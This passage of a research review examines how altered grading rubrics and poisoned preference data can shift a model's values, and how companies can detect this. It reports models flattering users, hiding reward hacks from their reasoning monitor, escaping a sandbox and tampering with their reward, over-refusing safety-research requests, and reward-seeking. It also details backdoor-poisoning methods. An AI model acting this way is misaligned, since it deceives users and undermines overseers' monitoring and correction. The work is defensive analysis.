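Three standard defences recovered only part of the lost agreement. The first was to show the judge two or four examples of correct verdicts before it started grading. In the largest case, four examples raised Gemma-3-27B's target agreement from 0.605 to 0.678, still far below the original 0.822. On real-world questions, two examples lowered the same judge's agreement from 0.583 to 0.512.

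Ding and colleagues also took a majority vote of three judge models. The vote recovered between 0.1 and 3.7 points of target agreement, which in the largest case remained 25.7 points below its original level. Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, but these three read the same altered text and tended to make the same ones.

The third defence required the rubric to pass a second benchmark. It helped most on real-world questions, where it reduced the fall in target agreement from 9.5 points to 4.3. It made no difference in the largest case, where the altered rubric passed both benchmarks and target agreement still fell by 27.9 points. That rubric's agreement on the second benchmark rose from 0.869 to 0.892. The researchers applied this stricter test to rubrics they already had, so the results may overstate how well it would work against an editor who knew about the second benchmark.

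None of these defences examined the judge's verdicts on the target domain, which the developer cannot check directly in the study's set-up. A company that trains its own model has the prompts for the training run, so it can test the judge on a sample of them, using answers written by the model in training. Drift is then much less likely to go unnoticed. The company has to collect new answers as training proceeds, because a later checkpoint may write answers unlike any in the original sample.

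### How many comparisons a check needs

Suppose an edit lowers a judge's agreement in one domain from 62% to 52%, about the size of the fall on real-world questions. If the team tests the old and new instructions on separate random samples, the number of comparisons it needs for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of agreement. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With p₁ = 0.62 and p₂ = 0.52, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4852 / 0.01, or about 380 comparisons per version, so the team would need human labels for about 760 comparisons in total.

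Detecting the effect of an edit takes fewer comparisons when the same answers are scored under both versions of the instructions. If each version is tested on a separate sample, one may score worse merely because its sample contained harder comparisons. Using the same sample for both removes that source of error, and only the verdicts that changed between versions are evidence of the edit's effect.

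Let b be the share of comparisons on which the old instructions gave the right verdict and the new ones the wrong verdict, and c the share on which the reverse happened. The number of shared comparisons needed is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

If b is 14% and c is 4%, agreement still falls by ten points, but the team needs only about 133 comparisons. If the two versions' verdicts are unrelated, the team again needs about 380. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses an equivalent formula based on the correlation between two sets of scores. Across 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, the paired test needed fewer items than the standard formula for separate samples, by a median factor of 2.15.

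The saving in human labour is larger still. Where both versions give the same verdict, a human label cannot show which is better, so people only have to label the comparisons where the verdicts differ. In this example, that is 18% of the 133 comparisons, or about 24. The labellers should not know which version gave which verdict.

A careless calculation can make the test too small. Kotawala found that three of five common formulas and software tools give half the required sample size when users apply a popular shortcut for paired data. A team that made this mistake would have about a 50% chance of detecting the fall instead of 80%, and might then be reassured when the test found none. *Judging the Judges* correctly describes such a result in its own test of 400 comparisons as "no evidence of effect" at that sample size, not "no effect".

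The same edit could go unnoticed in a benchmark's total score. If the domain is 2% of the benchmark, the edit would change overall agreement by only 0.2 points. With overall agreement near 70%, detecting that change with separate samples would take more than 800,000 comparisons per version. Re-scoring the same comparisons would reduce that to about 7,000, provided that no verdicts changed outside the domain. Testing the domain by itself takes 133.

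If 50 domains are tested separately, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless edit would set off two or three alarms on average. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per domain keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below about 5%, but raises the number of comparisons needed in each domain from 133 to about 290. For 50 domains that is roughly 14,500 comparisons, each scored twice, which is still far less work than the 320,000 gradings in one pass of the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiment.

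Harmless rewording also changes verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two prompts with the same meaning 20 times each on ten questions, and their majority verdicts differed on several questions. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on four kinds of task and found that rewording a request reduced agreement on all four, even after allowing for how often each judge disagrees with itself. It recommends measuring that self-disagreement first, as a reviewer does by running the old instructions twice before comparing them with the new ones. A reviewer who still treated every changed verdict as suspicious would reject most honest edits. A better sign of trouble is an imbalance between b and c, or changed verdicts that consistently favour one kind of answer.

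The imbalance between b and c is less reliable as a check when the edit concerns values. People may disagree about which verdict is right on a contested political question, so the human labels split, and b and c can look similar even if the judge has shifted consistently in one direction. For such topics, the team can instead count how many of the changed verdicts favour each side. If 34 of 40 changed verdicts on immigration questions moved toward the same side, someone should investigate why, regardless of the human labels.

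### Finding the criterion responsible

Once a test shows that verdicts have changed, the reviewer still has to decide what to do about the edit. Asgari and colleagues offer a method for rubrics in which an answer must satisfy every criterion to pass. The method divides responsibility for each rejection equally among the criteria the answer failed. If a flawed answer fails three criteria, for example, each receives a third of the credit. Blame for rejecting good answers is divided the same way. The totals show which criteria help reject flawed answers and which mainly reject good ones.

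Deletions are easier to review when the reviewer can see how many flaws each criterion has caught and how many correct answers it has rejected. Of 186 criteria that Claude models removed during self-review, 78 had caught a flaw that no other criterion caught, and only 2 had ever rejected a correct answer. A reviewer who saw only the edit would have known that a vague line was gone, but not that some flawed answers would now pass.

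The researchers built this into an approval step for rubric changes. The step compares results on labelled answers before and after an edit, protects criteria that came from human labels, and uses the credit and blame totals to decide which changes to accept. When tested on ten series of revisions that had drifted, it kept nine within five points of their starting quality, using 36 labelled reports. Those series drifted through well-meant revision, not deliberate attempts to get past the approval step. The sample is also too small to detect a mild edit confined to one subject, so the step would work best alongside the larger tests of each domain.

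A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user was upset about a failed presentation, and the judge correctly preferred the more sympathetic reply, but only because it used bullet points. Training a model with such a judge can teach the model to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy. When Lai and colleagues compared two judges, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 37% to 62% of its correct verdicts, depending on the benchmark, and Qwen3-14B did so for 20% to 40%.

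Reading the judge's reasons could therefore expose an edit before it changes many verdicts. If the approved instructions tell a medical judge to reward accuracy and its explanations begin to mention a particular drug company's reputation, a reviewer has reason to investigate even if every verdict still matches the human label. Lai and colleagues automated this kind of check by having a strong model compare each explanation with a reference. The reference has to come from the approved instructions, and anyone who can edit the judge's instructions must not be able to edit the reference.

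## How much of the training signal has to be altered

The fourth premise is that training turns an edit to the grading instructions into a shift in the model's values. Whether this happens depends partly on how much of the training signal the edit alters. The closest evidence comes from research on poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts part of a model's training data to make it misbehave. Published experiments corrupt anywhere from 0.00016% of the training data to 30% or more. The range is wide partly because the experiments plant different behaviours at different stages of training.

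### Poisoned preference labels

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who mislabels some of a chatbot's training comparisons. The annotator wants a backdoor that makes the chatbot comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present and behave safely otherwise. The experiments used Anthropic's public harmlessness data and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The labels train a reward model, whose scores then train the chatbot. The table shows how often the smaller reward model scored the safer of two answers higher.

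| Comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Mislabelling 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the total, made the reward model less accurate than chance when the trigger appeared. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall at any level of mislabelling tested, so a routine check would not have detected the problem.

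The chatbot was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared in it only when the annotator had mislabelled about 5% of the comparisons. Mislabelling 3% was enough if the attack targeted only one harmful topic, but the effect then spread little to other topics. Rando and Tramèr attribute this resistance partly to the second stage of training, in which the annotator can neither choose the chatbot's answers nor label them. They also assumed that nobody checks the labels, so an attacker might have to mislabel more comparisons at a company that does.

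*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 open models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. Four attacks poisoned 3% of the data to make a model mention a particular brand or political subject, and four others poisoned 5% to make its answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. All eight depended on a trigger, and without it most models behaved almost exactly like clean ones.

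The effect varied widely between models. With the trigger present, the share of answers mentioning the target rose by an average of 82 percentage points in one 14-billion-parameter model, but by less than one point in a 9-billion-parameter model from another family. Whether larger models were more or less affected depended on the family. Helpfulness fell far more than honesty did.

Fu and colleagues also varied the dose from 0.01% to 5%. For a small model called Phi-2 and one of the brands, they fitted this equation, in which the dose is a fraction (0.01 for 1%):

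log(frequency of mentions) = 93.94 × dose − 7.22

According to this equation, the brand appears in about 0.07% of answers with no poison, 0.2% at a dose of 1%, and 8% at 5%. Nearly all of the effect for this model therefore comes at the top of the range, although the researchers conclude that even a little poisoned data can change a model dramatically. The equation is only a rough summary, since similar fits for two larger models predict frequencies above 100% at a dose of 5%.

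Later work covers both larger and smaller fractions. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted the PoisonBench procedure and poisoned 10% of the pairs to make two models express a negative view of AI without being asked. The models learned to favour the negative answer in a pair, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote themselves. *SAFER* (2025) cites one study in which 0.5% poisoned data planted a backdoor through DPO, and another in which flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model.

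### The 250-document result

In the best-known study of how much training data an attacker must alter, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the pretraining data. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish in response to a trigger, while 100 documents had no such effect. The 250 documents worked about equally well in the smallest and largest models, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

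Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when models learned to imitate example answers after pretraining. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where about 200 poisoned samples were enough regardless of dataset size.

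These counts are a poor guide to how many labels a grading edit would have to alter. A trigger hardly ever appears in clean data, which probably explains why adding more clean data does so little to weaken what the model learns about it. With a general preference, such as one for cautious advice, every correctly graded answer on the same subject counteracts the altered labels, so their share of the data matters as well as their number.

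Reinforcement learning also differs from pretraining in that a judge's scores can only reinforce what the model already writes, whereas pretraining teaches a model to predict whatever text it receives. If an altered criterion rewards a behaviour that appears in 0.1% of answers, and the model writes 16 answers to each prompt, only about 1.6% of prompts will produce any examples to reward. By contrast, the answers to almost any request for advice vary in how cautious they are. An edit that changes the emphasis among familiar qualities will therefore have many more examples to reinforce than one that asks for something new.

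More complicated behaviour also seems to take more data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a simple backdoor with a fixed response took fewer than 1,000 training samples. A loyalty to one politician, active only under certain conditions, took a file of about 60,000 conversations and still appeared in only about 70% of the test conversations meant to activate it. The researchers then diluted the poison to 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data but kept the number of poisoned samples the model saw at about 48,000. The loyalty appeared in 55% to 65% of test conversations, with no clear trend. This fits the finding that dilution offers little protection, but 48,000 samples is nearly 200 times the earlier figure of 250. None of these experiments measured how much data it takes to shift a model's values in general.

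### Compromised judge models

An attacker can also corrupt the judge, the language model that grades answers, by poisoning its training data. In *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), poisoning 1% of that data raised the average score the judge gave to a model the attacker favoured from 1.4 to 4.6 out of 5. GPT-4o-mini, which nobody had tampered with, gave the favoured model's answers about 1.6.

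The size of the effect depended on the attacker's access. When the attacker poisoned 10% of the data and had full control over which examples to alter, the judge gave the favoured model the top score 94% of the time. An attacker who could only post text on the web, without control over its labels, raised the average score from 1.3 to 2.3 in one version of the experiment but did not raise it in the other two. An insider's access would be closer to that of the first attacker. However, Tong and colleagues also let the attacker train the favoured model to mark its answers in a way the judge would recognise, and they tested the judges on only 80 prompts.

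Averaging the weights of two judge models removed the effect, cutting the rate of top scores from 94% to zero. This works when the fault is in the judge's weights. It would not help against an altered grading instruction, because a judge with sound weights would still follow that instruction.

### Scope and flip rate

A poisoner usually has to add or corrupt examples one by one. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes attackers who add new comparisons from those who can only flip the labels on existing ones, and describes the second group as more constrained. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the minimum cost of the flips needed to steer a reward model towards a chosen target.

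A grading edit is also limited to changing labels or scores, but the insider's effort does not grow with the number of changes. One altered line relabels every comparison it touches, including comparisons between answers the model has yet to write. The dose depends on how many comparisons the line applies to (its scope) and how often it reverses the verdict (its flip rate):

share of all labels flipped = scope × flip rate

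If a domain contains 3% of the prompts and the edit flips 20% of its labels, the edit changes 0.6% of all labels (0.03 × 0.20 = 0.006). The table compares this with two other invented cases.

| What the edit changes | Scope | Flip rate | Share of all labels | Flipped labels per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A line in the shared template | 100% | 4% | 4% | 40,000 |
| The rubrics for one domain | 3% | 20% | 0.6% | 6,000 |
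| A criterion for one topic | 0.1% | 60% | 0.06% | 600 |

The flip rate must be at least as large as the fall in agreement, so the falls that Ding and colleagues measured make flip rates of 4% and 20% plausible.

A dose of 0.6% would be slightly more than Rando and Tramèr needed to corrupt a reward model and far less than they needed to corrupt the chatbot. But the higher threshold for the chatbot may not apply to a grading edit. The annotator's attack was weak in the second stage because the annotator could not label the chatbot's own answers, whereas a judge with altered instructions does label them. On the other hand, a small change in emphasis tends to flip close calls, which probably teach the model less than a clear reversal between a safe answer and a harmful one.

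Counting flipped preferences can also understate how much an edit alters the training signal. When a judge scores answers one at a time, an edit can change the signal by widening or narrowing the gap between two answers' scores, even if the same answer still scores higher.

### Random errors and consistent ones

Some research suggests that reinforcement learning tolerates a fair amount of error in its rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a grader that marks answers as right or wrong and makes random mistakes. The direction of learning depends on:

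J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A false positive is a bad answer that the grader passes, and a false negative is a good answer that it fails. J is 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. If J is above zero, the model still improves, but more slowly. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it learns the opposite of what the developer intended. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), however, reports that a model trained on randomly flipped rewards improves but settles at a lower accuracy, however long training lasts.

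Researchers disagree about how much error is tolerable in practice. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) states the optimistic view in its title. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that an influential result on robustness came from a supposedly noisy dataset that contained many correct answers.

Even the optimistic view is little reassurance about a grading edit, because the edit's errors are not random. Suppose again that an edit flips 20% of the labels in a domain. If the flips were random, both error rates would be 20% and J would be 0.6, so the model would still learn the intended lesson. Now suppose the same flips all fall on the quarter of comparisons in which one answer is more cautious than the other. The flip rate among those comparisons is 80%, and J is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6. The model would then learn the wrong lesson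 about caution and the right lesson about everything else. The formula describes right-or-wrong grading, so it is only approximate for comparisons, but it shows how an edit with a modest average error rate can completely reverse what the model learns about one quality.

### Breadth against visibility

A broad edit gives the model more to learn from but is easier to notice. If the line in the shared template changed the model's behaviour as often as it changed labels, about 40 answers in a general evaluation of 1,000 questions would differ. Banerjee and Aarne worry least about a broad political bias because it is easier to notice.

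The same evaluation would contain about 30 questions from the domain with altered rubrics, perhaps six of which would get different answers, and about one question on the single topic. An evaluator would almost certainly miss the narrowest edit, but that edit provides only 600 altered labels per million, all on one subject. Rando and Tramèr's single-topic attack suggests that such an edit might need less poisoned data than a general one but have little effect on other topics. A value shift has to extend beyond the graded tasks, so a very narrow edit is unlikely to cause one unless the model generalises from it.

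In their experiments on altered rubrics, Ding and colleagues applied each rubric to every training pair in the domain, so the results do not show how much of the training signal has to be altered.

The trade-off is also weaker when a company's evaluations do not resemble its training data. If a subject makes up 10% of the training prompts but almost none of the evaluation questions, an edit affecting that subject could be broad enough to teach the model something and still be hard to detect. Companies can prevent this by comparing the training prompts with the evaluation questions and adding questions on subjects that are common in training.

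### Inspecting the labels

A company can also look for altered labels and filter them out before they reach the model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that ordinary DPO performs quickly worse as the share of flipped labels rises. The paper also trained a model to estimate the chance that each label was wrong, and the estimates clearly separated flipped labels from correct ones.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a method that limits the effect of false labels without trying to identify them. It uses the difference between the two answers in each comparison to calculate how much flipping the label could influence the model, then removes or downweights the most influential comparisons. In a severe test, an attacker flipped the most influential 30% of 160,000 labels. Removing those comparisons cut a measure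 of the distance between the resulting model and a clean one from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attack aimed at a particular behaviour, the distance was only 9% smaller than with a similar method that kept all the data.

Yang and colleagues also found that when an attacker flips fewer labels, discarding good data along with the bad can harm the model more than the flips do. If only 0.6% of labels were flipped, their filter might well make the model worse. Their main results are for a much simpler kind of model than a chatbot.

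Filters that look for unusual labels can also fail against grading edits. If an edit flips 80% of the comparisons about caution, the remaining correct labels are the unusual ones, and a filter could delete them. Methods designed for random errors may not stop deliberate ones either. When Fu and colleagues tried a version of DPO built to handle noisy labels, the attack was almost as effective as before.

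The company can avoid the problem of the misleading majority by having a different judge model grade a random sample of training comparisons and comparing its verdicts with the original judge's. The second judge uses the approved rubric, from a copy that the rubric's editors cannot change. Running the original judge again under the approved rubric would reveal an altered instruction, but a judge corrupted in the way Tong and colleagues describe could give the same bad verdicts both times. A judge from another developer is less likely to be corrupted in the same way.

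The two judges will sometimes disagree even if nobody has altered anything. Suppose they normally disagree on 15% of comparisons, and an edit flips 20% of the labels in one domain, independently of those disagreements. The disagreement rate in that domain rises to 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 29%. A sample of 100 comparisons from the domain would probably be enough to detect the increase. As with checks on the judge, the company should sample each domain separately, because the rate across the whole training set would rise only from 15% to 15.4%.

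Finally, a language model can read the training data and flag suspicious items. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random conversations from each dataset for how concerning they were. At a dose of 12.5%, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. These counts are small, but even one correct flag could start an investigation.

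That monitor had an easier task than one looking for altered grading instructions, because the poisoned conversations encouraged extreme acts. Under an altered rubric, each answer may look ordinary and each verdict defensible. A monitor would have to examine many verdicts together, for example by checking whether the winning answers in a domain are more cautious or more favourable to one company than in the previous run. All of these checks are less reliable when the altered labels are few and resemble honest disagreement.

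## How far an altered reward spreads through a model

An edit that changes enough labels will teach a model something, but perhaps only for the tasks the edit covers. The fourth premise also requires the effect to reach other tasks, appear without prompting and survive later training. Several AI companies have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing, and their accounts are the best public evidence of how far such effects spread in large commercial models.

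### The goblin reward

ChatGPT users could once choose a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for playful, enthusiastic answers. OpenAI used a separate reward in training to encourage this style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the reward also unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problems.

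Responses with the Nerdy prompt made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with the prompt as without it: (66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5). Some of the remaining third were presumably ordinary, such as those in answers about fantasy games, so OpenAI also tracked mentions during training. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it, though from a much lower level.

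OpenAI had applied the reward only to Nerdy answers, so it concluded that the habit had spread from those to the model's other answers. Reusing the model's own answers for training probably made this worse. Developers often train new models on answers that earlier models wrote, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

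The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal habits. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. A larger increase with GPT-5.4 prompted the investigation that found the cause. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the cause was found, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool, to suppress goblin mentions.

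This effect was unusually easy to spot, because anyone could search for the word "goblin". A tendency towards caution, or towards one company's products, has no single keyword, and employees are less likely to find it funny enough to report. An insider's edit could therefore go unnoticed for longer than the goblins did, though a company would probably investigate a serious change more urgently than a funny one.

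The goblin references appeared outside the graded task, without prompting and in the next model, so they come close to passing all three tests for a value shift. But the tests measure only how far a change spreads and how long it lasts, so even a trivial verbal habit like this one can do well on them. The case shows that a reward applied in a small part of training can affect a model's behaviour well beyond that part, but it is weaker evidence that a preference people care about would spread in the same way.

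### Traits that rise without a reward of their own

OpenAI wanted playfulness, and the creatures came along with it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in the average level of a trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

The trait score s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers that show the trait more strongly tend to become more likely. E is an average over the model's answers, and Δs is the change in a given answer's trait score. For traits visible in the text, such as mentioning a goblin, Δs is zero because the update doesn't change what a given answer says.

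Suppose 20% of answers contain a creature metaphor, and one update makes each of those answers 1.2 times as likely. The other answers must become 0.95 times as likely, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The covariance between containing a creature metaphor and the change in likelihood is 0.20 × 1.2 − 0.20 × 1 = 0.04, so the share of answers with creature metaphors rises from 20% to 24%. This can happen even if the grading instructions never mention creatures, as long as answers that contain them tend to score well for some other reason.

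Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with 500 million parameters, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and training rewarded only correct answers, whether or not they matched the suggestion. The suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The researchers measured how much incorrect suggestions swayed the model on a fixed set of 512 test questions. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

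The equation can't predict whether a reward for Nerdy answers will spread to ordinary ones, because calculating ω requires the updated model. But it helps explain why an edit could have effects its author didn't intend. If cautious answers also tend to be longer and more formal, rewarding caution will probably make the model wordier and more formal, which gives evaluators more changes to notice. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

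### The flattering update

An earlier accident at OpenAI came closer to a change in values. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

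OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28, three days after the release. Before the release, automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release checks specifically measured sycophancy, and the company released the new version anyway.

OpenAI's new reward looked reasonable by itself, but it led the model to flatter people, partly by making an existing reward count for less. Nobody had written an instruction to flatter. Adding a criterion to a rubric can similarly reduce the share of every other criterion without changing their wording, so a reviewer who reads only the new line would miss the effect.

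Favouring a user's approval over honest advice affects a model's answers on many subjects, so this accident is better evidence of a value shift than the goblins are. But it offers little evidence about persistence, because OpenAI went back to an earlier version and the public never saw whether further training would have removed the flattery. The problem was also discovered quickly because it was obvious to millions of users. A milder version might have stayed in place, as the goblins did.

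### Grading the model's written reasoning

Developers read a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so they generally try not to reward or penalise that reasoning. Google and Anthropic have both rewarded or penalised it by accident.

In Google's case, a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing the task as intended) also reached the model's written reasoning. This happened in a small training run that was not part of any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards to estimate the effect of such penalties. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

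During training, the model's use of terms related to hacking fell by 61%, but features of its solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks it failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks rose in line with those features, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1), while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. In a comparable run where the grader was no longer shown the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to leave more of its hacks unmentioned.

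The penalty did not make the model averse to shortcuts, although a developer who read only its written reasoning might have thought it did. The accident also shows that a grading error can damage one of the methods a company would use to find such errors.

Anthropic has exposed its models' reasoning to graders several times. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The error affected three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

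Similar errors had happened before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate one that had affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training. (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning.) Graders had also seen the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

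*Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi's commentary on the Anthropic report of the same name, quotes new estimates that the company published in August 2026. The right-hand column of the table gives the chance that a random sample of 100 episodes would have included at least one with exposed reasoning.

| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning | Chance that 100 episodes include one |
|---|---|---|
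| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

The estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% reported in April, perhaps because the new figures count only episodes that Anthropic then trained on. Anthropic also said it had believed it had removed almost all sources of exposure, but later found more.

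Redwood Research argues that someone who read 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward code would probably have caught the error behind the 8% figure, provided they knew to look for exposed reasoning. It estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours. The table supports the first claim for the larger exposures, but a sample of 100 would probably have missed the smaller ones. The same kind of check could catch an altered grading template, because it examines the text the judge model reads.

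How far the effect spread is unclear. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate in cases with long written reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The exposed reasoning came from three other kinds of task, so if the exposure caused this increase, its effect spread beyond them. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, which could account for some of the increase. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report concluded that the exposure had substantially damaged the company's ability to monitor this model's reasoning. Redwood Research thinks that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, mostly for reasons other than these accidents.

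### When narrow training changes a model broadly

The accidents involved habits, flattery and silence, but deliberate experiments have produced much worse behaviour from narrow training, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code without disclosing its security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model gave misaligned answers, such as praising AI rule over humans, about 20% of the time. On a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

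In one control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. The flawed code was the same, but writing it no longer implied an intention to harm anyone. This suggests that the model had generalised from the kind of assistant that would give such an answer. Most edits to a rubric would reward answers that a well-meaning assistant could have written, so they probably wouldn't make a model hostile to humans. But a criterion that favours caution might still teach the model to be timid in general.

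Betley and colleagues used imitation training, whereas a grading edit usually works through reinforcement learning, where Anthropic has found a similar effect. In experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 models, its researchers taught a model about ways to hack rewards, then trained it on coding environments from real production runs. Once the model was hacking successfully in more than 2% of episodes, its behaviour worsened on all six misalignment tests. A comparison run that discouraged hacking did not show this pattern.

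Anthropic repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2026. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that a model had hacked in an actual training run or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

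These experiments are good evidence that rewards can change behaviour far beyond the graded tasks. They are weaker evidence about what an insider's edit would do, because the researchers chose environments that rewarded cheating and trained heavily on them. Smaller changes seem to have much less effect. Anthropic's April report says the company had not found that small modifications to its production training "readily result in coherent or subtle misalignment". It cautions that the studies behind this conclusion used Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview.

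This is the strongest evidence against the fourth premise, since a rubric edit is a small modification to production training. However, coherent misalignment means that a model consistently pursues a goal its developer would reject, and a value shift can be much milder. In a milder case from the same report, a model had begun refusing too many legitimate requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced this to an imbalance between datasets meant to make its agents safer, which had taught the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. Correcting the balance reduced the refusals without any training on safety research requests.

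Anthropic uses the term proxy misalignment for cases in which each training example may look harmless, but together the examples teach the model something nobody wanted. A grading edit that leads a judge model to score cautious answers slightly too high would fit this description. Anthropic expects such problems to be less severe than others but concedes that they are harder to detect during training. In its tests, a key part of its training monitor reliably caught several datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and about 90% of realistic reward hacks. Those results give little evidence about whether it would catch a set of reasonable answers with a slight overall bias.

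### Adopting a criterion or pleasing a grader

Suppose a judge model rewards caution, and the trained model becomes more cautious. The trained model may have come to favour caution itself, or it may have learned that whoever grades its answers rewards caution, and would then be cautious only while it expects to be graded. Højmark and colleagues call the second possibility reward-seeking. Both kinds of model would give the same answers during training, but their answers would differ when they expected the grader to reward something else or expected not to be graded.

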